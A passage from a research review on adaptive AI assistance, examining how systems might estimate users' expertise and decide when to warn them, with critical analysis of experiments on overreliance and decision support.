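Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009), in *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, reported a clearer advantage for adaptive help. Sixteen people supervised simulated uninhabited aircraft and ground vehicles while watching a map for changes. In some missions they had no help, and in others a target-recognition aid always came on halfway through. In the adaptive missions, the aid came on then only if the person had detected fewer than half of the four changes so far. In the second half of the missions, people detected 22.6% of changes without the aid, 42.9% when it always came on and 57.8% in the adaptive missions.

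However, the rule switched the aid on in 60 of the 64 adaptive missions, so people got almost the same help whether or not the system was adaptive. Even perfect detection in the other four missions would have added less than four points, so something else must explain most of the 15-point difference. Four changes are also too few to measure how well someone detects them. Someone who detects half of all changes in the long run will detect fewer than two out of four about 31% of the time.

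### What users declare

The easiest way to estimate what users can judge is to ask them, for example with a profile setting where they list their fields. But users may misjudge their own expertise, and a job title is weak evidence of what someone knows about neighbouring fields.

*RecQuest* (Kostric, Gadiraju and Balog, 2025) compared people's ratings of their own knowledge with their scores on a factual test. It collected 515 conversations in which people used a shopping chatbot to find a particular laptop, bicycle or other product that fitted a short story. Self-ratings and test scores were only weakly related. Self-declared novices found the right product 44.4% of the time, compared with 36.4% for self-declared experts. However, people who scored in the top fifth on the test succeeded more often than those in the bottom fifth (40.4% compared with 35.9%).

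Kostric and colleagues see the first result as evidence of the Dunning-Kruger effect and conclude that researchers should use tests instead of self-ratings. The weak relationship between the two does suggest that self-ratings are unreliable. But the top and bottom fifths contain only about 100 people each, so the difference between them could easily be due to chance. The test may measure knowledge better, but it did little to predict who would succeed at the task.

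### What a system can infer

A system can also estimate expertise without interrupting people, because experts and novices write somewhat differently. In the shopping conversations, people with high test scores mentioned an average of 9.0 specific product features, compared with 6.8 for people with low scores.

The difference is too small to classify individuals well. Language models that used the conversations to sort people into three levels of knowledge were right 21–49% of the time, and the best specially trained model was right 52%. The middle level covered everyone between the 20th and 80th percentiles, so always answering "intermediate" would probably have been right about 60% of the time.

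A single question contains even less information. In *Clarify User Expertise*, Cao and Huang (2026) gave GPT-4o each exam-style question five times and asked it to place the asker at one of five levels, from novice to expert, or answer "unknown". Agreement among its five answers scored only 41 on one set of questions and 31 on another, where 0 is chance agreement and 100 is perfect agreement. Some prompting methods gave more consistent answers, but on the second set this was largely because the model answered "unknown" about 90% of the time.

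Often, though, the right estimate of what a user can judge is "unknown." A physicist and a teenager can paste in the same question about quantum mechanics, and even a better model can't determine from the wording which of them is asking.

Longer records help only up to a point. *Can AI Guess What You Know?* (2026) describes a system that used 27,188 Slack messages from 43 people at work to estimate how much they knew about various subjects. Twenty-seven of them rated their own knowledge from 0 to 100. The system was tested with seven models, and each model's estimates differed from these ratings by an average of 21 to 33 points. If the ratings were spread evenly over the scale, guessing 50 every time would be off by 25 on average. Estimates were worse for people with very few messages, but beyond a low minimum, more messages didn't reliably improve them. It's unclear how much of the difference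 was due to the models, since the self-ratings may have been wrong too.

*ExPerT* (2026) uses typing behaviour as well as the wording of the question. Its model starts from earlier examples of the user's questions, then makes a limited adjustment for the current one. It counts hesitations and corrections only when the user is typing a technical term. This could help distinguish someone who knows a term from someone copying it letter by letter, but users may also hesitate because they are typing on a phone or in a second language.

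*Speaking the Right Language* (2025) analysed 25,033 conversations with Microsoft's Copilot. In 57.4% of them, the replies were written for someone with more expertise than the user had shown, and in 4.2% for someone with less. Copilot wasn't deciding whether to warn anyone, but a system that overestimated users' expertise this often would give too few warnings.

A system can get better evidence of what a user can judge by asking a question or two before it answers. Cao and Huang built a system that tests what the user knows about the subject and how they reason about it. It asked an average of 1.2 questions and estimated expertise nearly three times as accurately as existing methods. But it had learned what to ask by practising on simulated users, which were language models with parts of the relevant knowledge hidden. Real people have less tidy gaps in their knowledge, and they can look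 up an answer before replying. Knowing the subject, which these questions test, also isn't quite the same as being able to notice a mistake in an answer about it.

*AI Assistants Overassist* (2026) gives some idea of how much a better estimate of a user's ability could help. In the study, language models and people monitored a student working on 30 brain teasers and decided whether to step in. On the six that the student would have solved alone, the models stepped in 72% of the time without full information and never with it. People stepped in about as often with full information (40%) as without it (37%). Six problems are very few, but the result suggests that models can hold back when it is clear that help is unnecessary, and that determining this is the harder part.

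### What users demonstrate

The most direct way to find out whether someone can catch an AI's errors is to show them AI answers, some right and some wrong, and note which ones they reject. A legal drafting tool could occasionally insert a clause with a known mistake, record whether the lawyer objects, and correct the clause before she uses it.

A test of skill at the task would often be easier to arrange, since exams already exist for many subjects. It is an imperfect substitute because producing an answer differs from judging one. A reader may see that a proof contradicts itself without being able to write a proof. People who can solve a problem may also accept a wrong answer to it. Boston Consulting Group's consultants could usually solve the problem that GPT-4 got wrong, but some of those who had GPT-4 followed its answer. Judging by a test of their unaided work, many of them would have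 seemed able to catch the error they accepted.

A skill test also doesn't show whether people notice a claim or bother to check it. Someone may know that a drug interacts with grapefruit juice and still skim past an AI's claim that it doesn't. Planting errors in ordinary work would test for this as well as for skill, but the score wouldn't show whether someone didn't notice the error, didn't bother to check it or couldn't tell that it was wrong.

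The test must also include right answers. A user who rejects everything will catch every planted error but would be a terrible judge of a system that is right 95% of the time. To use the formula from the section on when checking is worthwhile, the system needs both d, the share of wrong answers that the user spots, and f, the share of right answers that the user wrongly rejects.

Even a well-designed test can overestimate how well people will catch errors in everyday use. Since people tend to miss rare errors, someone who catches half the errors in a test where every second answer is wrong may catch a smaller share in everyday use, where errors are rarer. People who know they are taking a test may also read more carefully. And planted errors may be easier to spot than the model's own mistakes, such as applying a law that has since changed.

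### When is a warning worth the interruption?

Once a system has a test score, it can estimate whether a warning will save more time than it takes. The figures in the following example are illustrative.

Suppose a user has caught 2 of 10 planted errors. The obvious estimate is that they catch 20% of errors, but with so little evidence it makes sense to combine the score with a prior, which is an assumption about the catch rate before any testing. A uniform prior, written Beta(1,1), treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After k catches out of n errors, the estimated catch rate is then

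d = (k + 1) / (n + 2)

For this user it is 3/12, or 0.25. If p is the chance that the answer is right, h is the share of missed errors that the warning prevents, and L is the time lost to an uncaught error, the warning saves on average

(1 − p) × (1 − d) × h × L

Suppose an answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, a missed error wastes 60 minutes, and a warning halves the user's chance of missing an error. For a user who would otherwise miss 75% of errors, the warning saves an average of 0.1 × 0.75 × 0.5 × 60 = 2.25 minutes, so it is just worthwhile if the interruption takes two minutes. For a user who caught 8 of 10 errors, the estimated catch rate is 0.75 and the warning saves only 0.75 minutes, so the system should not show it.

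The table shows what happens if the chance of an error changes and everything else stays the same.

| Chance that the answer is wrong | Minutes saved, user who caught 2 of 10 | Minutes saved, user who caught 8 of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| 10% | 2.25 | 0.75 |
| 30% | 6.75 | 2.25 |

The user's ability affects whether to give the two-minute warning only when the answer's chance of being wrong is between about 9% and 27%. At 5% neither user should get the warning, and at 30% both should. A system with a good estimate of its user's ability will therefore still warn at the wrong times if it can't distinguish its good answers from its bad ones. Steyvers and colleagues found that language models have some information about which of their answers are good.

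Ten planted errors give only a rough estimate of a user's catch rate. For the user who caught 2 of 10, the 95% interval runs from 6% to 52%, so the warning could save between 1.4 and 2.8 minutes. It is worth two minutes only if the true catch rate is below a third, and there is about a 23% chance that the rate is higher than that. For the user who caught 8 of 10, the interval runs from 48% to 94%. The system should still act on its best estimate, since the average saving depends only on the average catch rate, but it shouldn't treat either estimate as final. If a user caught 20 of 100 planted errors, the interval would narrow to 13–29%, but few people would put up with that many.

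The prior also matters a lot at first. Under the uniform prior, a new user has an estimated catch rate of 0.5, so the warning would save 1.5 minutes and the system would not show it. But Shaw and Nave's participants rejected only about 27% of the wrong answers they saw. If new users started at that rate, the estimated saving would be 2.2 minutes, and the system would warn all of them until their results showed they didn't need it. I think basing the prior on other users' results makes more sense than using a uniform one, provided those users did similar tasks.

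The warning's effect is probably the least certain figure in the example. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, forced reflection reduced overreliance by only a quarter. If the warning here also prevented only a quarter of missed errors, it would save 1.1 minutes and would not be worthwhile for either user. Warnings can also make people reject right answers. If this one led the weaker user to reject another 3% of right answers, losing ten minutes each time, the average loss would be 0.9 × 0.03 × 10 = 0.27 minutes, enough to bring the saving below two minutes.

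A warning may also work worst for the people who seem to need it most. It can help users who would recognise an error if they looked, but it doesn't give anyone the knowledge to judge an answer. For users who lack that knowledge, the system might do better to show the relevant passage in a source, suggest a person to ask or decline to answer. The system would therefore need to know why a user missed the planted errors. It could find out by asking them directly whether an answer is right. If they then catch most errors, they can judge the answers and only need a reason to check.

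Updating the estimate is also hard because when a user accepts an ordinary answer, the system can't determine whether they missed an error. If it had detected an error, it could have corrected it. The system can update the estimate only from planted errors and from mistakes discovered later, for example when a program fails a test or a citation turns out not to exist. It should also keep separate records for answers with and without warnings. If a user catches errors only because of the warnings, and the system treats these catches as evidence that they don't need warnings, it will stop warning them and they will start missing errors again.

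### Capability-Conditioned Scaffolding

Yang and Ma have proposed a simpler design, Capability-Conditioned Scaffolding, which uses declared capability instead of test scores. It is intended for professional domain drift, in which professionals use AI in neighbouring fields where they can't reliably evaluate its output. Drift is a problem for any safeguard that depends on users feeling doubt, so the system uses a profile of the user's expertise to decide when to intervene.

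The profile divides subjects into three kinds:

- In strong domains, the user can reliably evaluate answers.
- In mixed domains, the user knows the context and some of the vocabulary but may not be able to tell whether the reasoning is sound.
- In weak domains, the user is in the position of a layperson.

A language model receives the profile along with the question and a set of instructions, called the routing policy. For strong domains, the model must answer directly and keep warnings to a minimum, though it may make an exception if the question is ambiguous or the reasoning unusually uncertain. For weak domains, it must state its uncertainty and tell users when they are at the limits of what they can judge. For mixed domains, it must compare the question with the profile before deciding how strongly to intervene.

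This comparison is part of a consistency check, which looks for mismatches between the expertise a user has declared and the evidence in the question. For example, someone might list statistics as a strong domain and then ask which p-value proves their theory is true. The question suggests they know less than they declared, so the system would have a reason to warn them anyway. Yang and Ma consider the check most important in mixed domains, where a question can use familiar terms but require expertise the user lacks. However, the check will miss the problem if the user has copied a well-phrased question from elsewhere.

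The design leaves out much of the five-step sequence. It mostly takes the user's capacity as given, and it doesn't determine whether an answer is correct. Yang and Ma also propose tracking how users delegate work over many sessions and adjusting the interventions accordingly, but they haven't tested this part.

Their pilot used questions from ten subjects in MMLU, a standard set of multiple-choice exam questions for language models. Two conditions used profiles of imaginary users. One was a researcher in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle language. The other was a literature specialist who was strong in philosophy and European history and weak in the technical subjects. A third condition had no profile. This gave 480 question-condition pairs, and the researchers repeated the evaluation on four models, two from OpenAI (GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5) and two from Anthropic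 (Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5).

The table shows how often the model intervened. The words in brackets give the domain type in each profile.

| Subjects | NLP researcher | Literature specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning, computer science | 3.3% (strong) | 100% (weak) |
| Medicine, law | 100% (weak) | 73.3% (weak) |
| Philosophy, European history | 90.0% (weak) | 0% (strong) |
| Professional psychology | 73% (mixed) | – |
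| Formal logic | 13% (mixed) | – |
| Econometrics | 3% (mixed) | – |

The questions were the same for both profiles, so the profile must have caused the reversal between the technical subjects and the humanities. With the NLP profile, all four models intervened on 0–3.3% of questions in strong domains, 93–100% of medical and legal questions, and 77–100% of humanities questions. The only intervention in machine learning and computer science was on an ambiguous question about counting the parameters of a Bayesian network, where intervening was arguably appropriate.

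### What the pilot shows

The pilot shows that language models will change their warnings to match a profile, so a designer could add such a system to an existing model without retraining it. The result isn't very surprising, because the pilot largely tested whether models follow instructions. The profile listed law as a weak domain, the instructions told the model to add warnings in weak domains, and the questions came from a law exam.

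The study doesn't show whether the warnings would help anyone. No people took part, so Yang and Ma couldn't measure whether users noticed more errors, checked more answers or made better decisions. They acknowledge this and describe the work as a test of the system's behaviour under controlled conditions. The profiles were also invented, so they were accurate by definition. A real NLP researcher might wrongly list econometrics as a strong domain because she uses regressions every day, and the system would then have little reason to warn her.

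Interventions on medicine and law questions fell from 100% to 73.3% when the profile changed, even though these were weak domains in both profiles. This left eight of the 30 questions without the intervention the instructions called for. The paper doesn't explain the drop, but the model may have treated some legal questions as close to a literature specialist's expertise.

Some of the paper's numbers are also inconsistent. It describes each of the ten subjects as supplying 30 questions, but reports results for only 30 questions in each group of two or three subjects. The main results for the NLP profile (3.3%, 100% and 90%) don't match those of any single model in the four-model comparison. These discrepancies don't cast doubt on the reversal, which is far too large to be due to chance, but they make the smaller differences harder to interpret.

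Even if the system works as intended, its warnings in weak domains may not help users much. If nearly every medical answer comes with a warning, the warning doesn't help the user decide which answers to check, and the user may get used to it, as Bo and colleagues expect of fixed disclaimers. The profile makes warnings differ between users and subjects, but to make them differ between right and wrong answers, the system would also need to estimate how likely each answer is to be wrong.

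The results for mixed domains matter most, because Yang and Ma expect drift there. With the same label and instructions, the model intervened on 22 of 30 psychology questions, 4 of 30 logic questions and 1 of 30 econometrics questions. Yang and Ma think the system responds to the content of a question as well as to the label. On this reading, logic and econometrics are close enough to an NLP researcher's training that she needs few warnings.

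The model may equally have failed to warn her where she needed it. Yang and Ma say they labelled these subjects as mixed because econometrics requires causal reasoning specific to the field, and formal logic shares notation with machine learning but uses different kinds of inference. By their account, an NLP researcher can't rely on her training to judge answers in either subject. Yet the model intervened in econometrics about as rarely as in her strong domains. It may have treated familiar notation as a sign of expertise, the same mistake that drift predicts for the user.

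The pilot doesn't show which reading is right, because Yang and Ma don't know how well NLP researchers judge answers about econometrics. They have released a set of synthetic professional scenarios for further testing, but these can't settle the question either, because the users in them are imaginary. Someone would have to show real NLP researchers a mixture of right and wrong answers about econometrics, logic and psychology. If they caught most of the errors in econometrics and few of those in psychology, the model was right to warn only about psychology of those two.

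## Do adaptive systems beat treating all users alike?

Researchers have tested several adaptive systems, and people usually did better with them than without them. But the improvement may have come from the help itself rather than from adapting it to the user. Suppose people who see an AI's advice decide correctly 70% of the time. Their overall accuracy rises to 76% if everyone has to answer before seeing the advice, and to 77% if only the users who seem likely to go wrong have to. The adaptive system beats no intervention by seven points, but adapting accounts for only one of those points. And if the AI alone is right 80% of the time, people would do better still by copying it.

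An adaptive system can therefore look good or bad depending on whether researchers compare it with no intervention, with the best intervention given to everyone, or with the AI alone. Only the second comparison shows whether adapting helps. There is some reason to expect it to, since the same help can affect people differently. For example, the tutorial in *Knowing About Knowing* seemed to help people who had overrated themselves but made those who had underrated themselves do worse.

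### Adaptive help compared with no intervention

Collins, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions*, tried to discourage people from consulting a language model on subjects they knew better than it did. A hundred people answered 60 multiple-choice questions on foreign policy, mathematics, computer science and biology, and could press a button to see the model's choice. The researchers estimated people's knowledge from a quiz with five questions per topic. In one of the two groups, people who had outscored the model on a topic had to press a second button, next to a message comparing their score with the model's. (The paper's formula gives the opposite rule, but its text describes this one.)

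People in this group looked at the model's answers less often, and their accuracy did not measurably change. They also looked less often in biology, where nobody had outscored the model and so nobody had to press the second button. This may have been underreliance. Messages on other topics had told people they were better than the model, and they may have assumed it was weak in biology too.

It isn't clear whether overreliance fell. People gave only a final answer, so the researchers couldn't tell who had followed the model and who had looked out of curiosity. The study also had no group in which everyone had to press the second button. Of the 53 people reported as having the adaptive version, 49 got the button for mathematics, 42 for foreign policy, 12 for computer science and none for biology. Putting it on every mathematics question would have treated nearly all of them as the adaptive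 version did. Five questions are also too few to measure what someone knows.

Srinivasan and Thomason measured reliance more directly in *Adjust for Trust*. In their experiment with a language model, 60 people answered two-option science questions, saw LLaMA-3.1-8B's answer, and could then change their own. They then learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI out of 10. For half of them, the system adapted to this rating by adding an argument for the AI's next answer if the rating was below 5, or for the other option if it was above 8.

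When trust was high, overreliance was 42.4% with the adaptive system and 56.4% without it. When trust was low, underreliance was 44.4% with the system and 65.1% without it. Both rates cover only cases where the person's first answer differed from the AI's. Across all these high-trust and low-trust moments, people made the right decision 67.8% of the time with the adaptive system and 58.4% without it.

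The system responded to users' trust rather than their capability. Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge that high trust isn't a mistake if the AI is much more accurate than the user. In another of their experiments, though, doctors accepted 26% of wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower.

Something other than trust may also explain part of the improvement. The system had the model answer each question ten times, and could present arguments for the other option only if at least one of those answers had chosen it. These arguments therefore appeared where the model was less certain, and might have helped people whatever their level of trust. The adaptive system may also have changed which people reported high trust, which would make the two groups' high-trust moments not quite comparable.

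Outside an experiment, a system would have to keep asking users how much they trust it. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from past interactions instead, but their best method's estimates correlated at only about 0.5 with people's own ratings.

### Adaptive help compared with the same help for everyone

Srinivasan and Thomason did include uniform help in earlier experiments with a simulated AI, which had 30 lay people or 20 doctors in each condition. Giving arguments for the AI's answer every time generally helped less than giving them only when trust was low, and it made the doctors' decisions less accurate. Arguments against the answer also seemed to work better if given only when trust was high. But the researchers tested for statistical significance only against no intervention, so the advantage over uniform help could be due to chance.

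Noti and Chen (2022) made the comparison on a larger scale in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*. They asked 1,096 online workers to estimate the risk that criminal defendants would break the terms of their pretrial release. Each person assessed 50 real defendants whose later behaviour the researchers knew. People first gave their own estimate, and the adaptive system then decided whether to show them a risk-assessment algorithm's estimate.

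The researchers had trained the adaptive system on 6,250 estimates from 250 people in an earlier experiment. It learned to predict whether the algorithm's estimate would be closer to the truth than the person's, based on the case and both estimates. It used the same rule for all users, so it adapted to their latest estimate but not to their past record.

Noti and Chen scored each final estimate in two ways. The outcome is 1 if the defendant broke the terms and 0 if the defendant kept them, and the error e is the distance between the outcome and the estimate. The linear score is 1 − e and the quadratic score is 1 − e². For example, a 30% risk estimate for someone who kept the terms gets a linear score of 0.70 and a quadratic score of 0.91.

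| When people saw the algorithm's estimate | Linear score | Quadratic score |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.560 | 0.719 |
| At random | 0.578 | 0.755 |
| Always | 0.578 | 0.770 |
| When the adaptive system chose to show it | 0.622 | 0.781 |
| Only when it was closer to the truth | 0.653 | 0.825 |
| Algorithm alone | about 0.60 | about 0.80 |

The adaptive system beat showing the advice every time on both scores. Showing the advice at random did not, so the improvement came from choosing the right occasions and not just from giving less advice. This is good evidence that adapting can help. Everyone had to answer before seeing any advice, so the comparison group already had a form of cognitive forcing. The last group in the table needed a system that knew the outcome in advance, so its scores are an upper limit.

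However, the adaptive system may have learned a simple rule, such as showing the advice only when it was lower than the person's estimate. When the two estimates differed, that rule would have been right about two thirds of the time, because about two thirds of the defendants kept to their terms and the lower estimate was always closer to the truth for them. The adaptive system was right about 74% of the time over all cases, including those where the estimates were the same and there was no reason to show the advice.

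The errors people made fit this explanation. If estimates above 30% count as high risk, people with the adaptive system wrongly rated 23% of the defendants who kept their terms, compared with 38% for people who always saw the advice. But they also missed 51% of the defendants who broke their terms, compared with 42% for people who always saw the advice, so a judge might not consider the adaptive system an improvement. The scores are also modest. Giving every defendant a 30% risk would have earned a quadratic score of about 0.78, the same as people with the adaptive system, and giving everyone zero would have earned a linear score of about 0.67, higher than any group.

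Noti and Chen don't report overreliance and underreliance separately, but their figures imply that the system withheld the algorithm's estimate in about a third of the cases where it would have been closer to the truth. A system that withholds bad advice to prevent overreliance will also withhold some good advice, which users then can't follow.

Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should I Trust*, based their system on each user's own performance. Their 289 participants predicted from five facts, such as age and occupation, whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They first judged 20 people without help. The system turned these judgements into if-then rules, which participants could correct. For each new case, it found the ten most similar people whose incomes it knew and used the rules to work out how the participant would have judged them. The participant's estimated chance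 of being right was the average over those ten of

w × c + (1 − w) × 0.5, where w = 2 / (2 + d)

Here c is 1 if the rules give the right answer and 0 if they don't, and d measures how much the person differs from the new case. Suppose the rules are right about eight of the ten. The estimate is 80% if all ten are identical to the new case, but 65% if each has a d of 2.

The system compared this estimate with the AI's confidence in its answer. The researchers tried three ways of using the comparison. The AI alone was right 70% of the time.

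| What participants saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 72.1% |
| AI's advice and its confidence, every time | 72.0% |
| The same, plus the participant's estimated chance of being right | 75.8% |
| Advice only after answering, if the participant was likelier to be right | 76.7% |
| Explanation without the answer, if the participant was likelier to be right | 75.4% |

Making people answer first when they were more likely to be right raised accuracy by 4.7 percentage points over always showing the advice with the AI's confidence, or about one more right answer in 20. The other two adaptive versions had smaller gains that could be due to chance. People agreed with wrong advice less often when they had to answer first or saw only the explanation, with no measurable change in how often they agreed with right advice. But when the AI was right with low confidence, people using the version that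 hid the answer did worse than those who always saw the advice.

This comparison is weaker than Noti and Chen's, because always showing the AI's confidence was no better than having no AI. The researchers did not test making everyone answer first. In the earlier experiment with photographs of meals, a forcing step applied to everyone reduced overreliance. Some or all of the improvement here may therefore have come from making people think, rather than from choosing when to do so.

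*Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that chooses among four kinds of help: none, an explanation without a recommendation, help on request, and a recommendation with an explanation. The researchers first gave 142 people these kinds of help at random while the participants chose exercises for imaginary characters. From the results, the system estimated the long-run benefit of each kind of help in each situation and chose the one with the highest estimate. The situation included how uncertain the AI was and how much the user enjoyed effortful thinking. This method is called offline reinforcement learning because the system learns from data already collected.

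In trials with 316 and 964 people, systems trained to maximise accuracy led to more accurate decisions than any other type of AI support the researchers tested. A system trained to help people learn taught better than the accuracy-trained one only in the first trial, and only among people who did not enjoy effortful thinking. These people also seldom asked for help when they had to request it, so offering help only on request may leave them without any.

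### Adapting to the person or to the question

Even when adaptive help beats uniform help, the system may have learned which questions are hard rather than what a particular user can judge. For example, a system that withholds the AI's answer whenever the AI is uncertain would vary its help by question but treat all users alike. Buçinca and colleagues' system used both the AI's uncertainty and a personality trait, so we can't tell from its overall advantage how much each contributed.

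Bhatt, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies*, tried to separate the two. Their system, Modiste, begins with no information about the user. After every answer, it updates its estimate of how often that user goes wrong on similar questions with each kind of help. It then chooses the help with the lowest value of

estimated error − exploration bonus

Modiste subtracts a bonus from the user's estimated error with each kind of help, then chooses the kind with the lowest result. The bonus is larger for help it has tried less often. Suppose a user's estimated error is 30% with a chatbot's answer and 35% without it, and the bonuses are 2 and 10 percentage points. The results are 28% and 25%, so Modiste withholds the chatbot's answer to collect more data on how the user does alone.

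In one experiment, 30 people identified animals in 100 images each. For each image, they received either no help, an AI's prediction or a summary of other people's votes. The best version of Modiste, which personalises the help, led to fewer errors than always giving the same kind. It also beat a policy that varied the help from image to image but treated all users alike, which is the comparison needed to show that personalising helps.

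But each group had only five people, and the researchers counted only the last ten images, after Modiste had time to learn. They also made the AI better on deer and cats and the votes better on horses and frogs. The best help for each animal was presumably much the same for everyone, so Modiste may have done better mainly by learning about the images rather than about individual users.

In the other experiment, 50 people answered 60 exam questions, with or without answers from text-davinci-003, an early OpenAI language model. People made fewer errors with Modiste than with no help, but on average no fewer than when they were always shown the model's answer. The model was good at three of the four subjects, so most people benefited from seeing its answers. Modiste learned to withhold the model's mathematics answers from some people who were strong at mathematics. Bhatt and colleagues measured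 only errors, so neither experiment shows what happened to overreliance or underreliance.

*Who Should I Trust* gives some idea of how much it helps to have information about the user. Its preliminary study of 30 people looked at cases where either the person or the AI was right, but not both. A rule based only on the AI's confidence identified which was right in 66.7% of these cases, and the system that also estimated the person's chance of being right did so in 76.4%. This is a useful gain, but the AI's confidence alone supplied much of the information.

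These systems also measured different abilities. The quiz and the income predictions tested whether people could produce right answers. Modiste came closer to measuring evaluative capacity, because it recorded whether people made mistakes when they could see the AI's answer. Srinivasan and Thomason criticize its assumption that people will keep responding to each kind of help in the same way, even though their trust changes as they see the AI succeed and fail. They also describe a 2025 study by Swaroop and colleagues that estimated how likely each user was to overrely on the AI by using probe questions, which are the most similar of these measures to planting errors.

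### Adaptive help compared with the AI alone

An adaptive system can outperform every uniform intervention and still leave people performing worse than the AI. Noti and Chen's participants did better than the algorithm on the linear score but worse on the quadratic score. The quadratic result matters more because the linear score can reward people for estimating zero risk even when they believe the risk is 30%.

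People using the adaptive versions in *Who Should I Trust* scored five to seven points higher than the AI. But the researchers had chosen cases on which the AI would be about as accurate as unaided people. A much more accurate AI would leave fewer cases where the user was right and the AI wrong. Buçinca and colleagues also report that people using the accuracy-trained system could outperform both the AI and people working alone.

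The table brings together what the trials found about these comparisons and about reliance.

| Trial | Compared with the same help for everyone | Compared with the AI alone | Effect on reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collins and colleagues | Not tested | Not tested | Fewer people looked at the AI's answers; overreliance not measured |
| *Adjust for Trust* | Seemed better, with no test of significance | Not tested | Less overreliance at high trust, less underreliance at low trust |
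| Noti and Chen | Better | Better on one score, worse on the other | Not reported separately |
| *Who Should I Trust* | Better than always showing the AI's confidence; not tested against making everyone answer first | Better | Less overreliance, no measurable change in underreliance |
| Buçinca and colleagues | Better for accuracy, inconsistent for learning | Better | Main results concern accuracy and learning |
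| Bhatt and colleagues | Better on images, no different on exam questions | Not tested | Not measured |

### From short questions to open-ended work

People in these trials answered dozens of short questions of the same kind, each with a known answer, so the researchers could train a system on past decisions or correct its estimates as it went. Someone using a chatbot may ask for a recipe, a letter to a landlord and an explanation of a blood test in the same afternoon. An adaptive system would then have few similar cases to learn from and would seldom get feedback on whether its answers were right.

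Several of the systems also withheld the AI's answer or delayed it until the user had given their own. That makes sense when the user can estimate a risk or choose between two options unaided. But a user who asks for a draft contract usually has no draft of their own, so withholding the answer would leave them with nothing. A long answer can also contain one false claim among 30 true ones, so the system would have to flag individual claims rather than show or withhold the whole answer. None of these trials tested that. Capability-Conditioned Scaffolding is meant for this kind of professional work, but its pilot had no human participants.

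Three of the trials did use language models, but only to answer multiple-choice questions, and the models in at least two of them are now well behind the best available. Choosing who sees the AI's answer may help less as models improve. In Bhatt and colleagues' exam experiment, most people were better off with the model's answer, so a system that always showed it did as well as one that adapted. A stronger model's answers would probably benefit more people, in more subjects. The remaining problem would be helping users catch the model's occasional errors, which is harder than deciding whether to show them its answers.

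Some lessons probably carry over. The results from Noti and Chen's random group show that giving less advice is not enough, and that a system also has to choose well when to give it. In the same group, people who happened to see the advice less often were somewhat more likely to accept it (correlation −0.23). If people respond to warnings in the same way, they would take rare ones more seriously, which would be a reason to reserve warnings for the users and answers that need them. The drop in biology look-ups in Collins and colleagues' study also suggests that telling users an AI is weak in one subject may put them off using it in another where it is strong.

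Adaptive systems for open-ended work may be easiest to try in programming and legal research, where failed tests and missing citations would expose some of the errors users accept.

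## What can go wrong when a system judges its user's competence?

An adaptive system has to act on an estimate of what its user can judge, and some estimates will be wrong. A drafting tool that overestimates a tax lawyer's knowledge of employment law won't warn her about a clause she can't evaluate. If it underestimates an employment specialist's knowledge, he has to read a statute he already knows before he can paste the clause.

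### Missing and needless warnings

Which mistake is worse depends on how much harm an uncaught error would do. The two users in the earlier example catch an estimated 25% and 75% of errors. In this example, each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong. A warning takes two minutes and halves the user's chance of missing an error. The table shows the average loss per answer when the system mistakes one user for the other.

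| Time lost to an uncaught error | Weaker user wrongly gets no warning | Stronger user wrongly gets a warning |
|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 0.25 minutes | 1.25 minutes |
| 80 minutes | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| 120 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 0.5 minutes |
| 10 hours | 20.5 minutes | No cost; the warning saves 5.5 minutes |

When an error wastes an hour, a needless warning does more harm than a missing one. When it wastes two hours, a missing warning does five times as much harm as a needless one, so the system should withhold the warning only if the chance that this is the stronger user is above five in six. When it wastes ten hours, both users should get the warning, so the system doesn't need its estimate of the user.

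In Capability-Conditioned Scaffolding, Yang and Ma tell the model to keep warnings to a minimum in domains where the user is strong, however much harm an error might do.

Losing a warning may do less harm than the table suggests. The model in Yang and Ma's pilot gave no warnings in the mixed domains when it had no profile, so a user wrongly rated strong may get no less help than from an ordinary chatbot. Warnings may also achieve little, since people who doubt an answer don't always check it. If the warning prevented only a quarter of missed errors, and an error wasted two hours, a weaker user who didn't get the warning would lose 0.25 minutes instead of 2.5.

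New users have no record, so a system that estimates their competence from other people's results will overrate some and underrate others. An experienced user's record goes out of date. A lawyer who caught every planted error last year may not have read this year's judgments, and skills can fade, as may have happened to the colonoscopy doctors in Poland. A system can give recent results more weight and let old ones expire, but it then has to plant errors more often.

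People may also claim expertise they lack, for instance because they are in a hurry and ticking "expert" removes a delay. Even honest claims can be too high. Marcoccia and colleagues found that AI advice raised people's confidence more when they had no money at stake. People have no money at stake when they fill in a profile either, so a system should at least have them rate themselves before it shows them any answers. It could also let a claim of expertise remove only the warnings about minor harms until the user has caught some planted errors.

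### When no warning looks like approval

A system that overrates a user's competence might not give them a warning they need. The user would then be worse off than with an ordinary chatbot if they took the lack of a warning to mean the answer was right. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) found this problem with news headlines. Putting warnings on some false headlines made the headlines without warnings seem more accurate.

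In the researchers' first study, 5,271 people rated the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false headlines. Some participants saw the notice "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" on half of the false headlines. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave those headlines an average rating of 0.187, compared with 0.220 for false headlines among people who saw no notices. But they rated the false headlines without the notice slightly higher, at 0.229, and the true ones at 0.542 rather than 0.530. These effects are small, but when the researchers asked some participants what a missing notice meant, 21.5% thought fact-checkers had verified the headline.

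A blunter label had larger effects. In the second study, 1,568 people decided which headlines they would consider sharing, and some of them saw the word "FALSE" stamped on three quarters of the false headlines. This group would consider sharing 16.1% of the stamped headlines and 36.2% of the unstamped false ones, compared with 29.8% of false headlines among people who saw no stamps. If both effects stayed the same size, stamping less than about a third of false headlines would increase the sharing of false news overall. They probably wouldn't stay the same size, since a missing stamp means less when stamps are rare.

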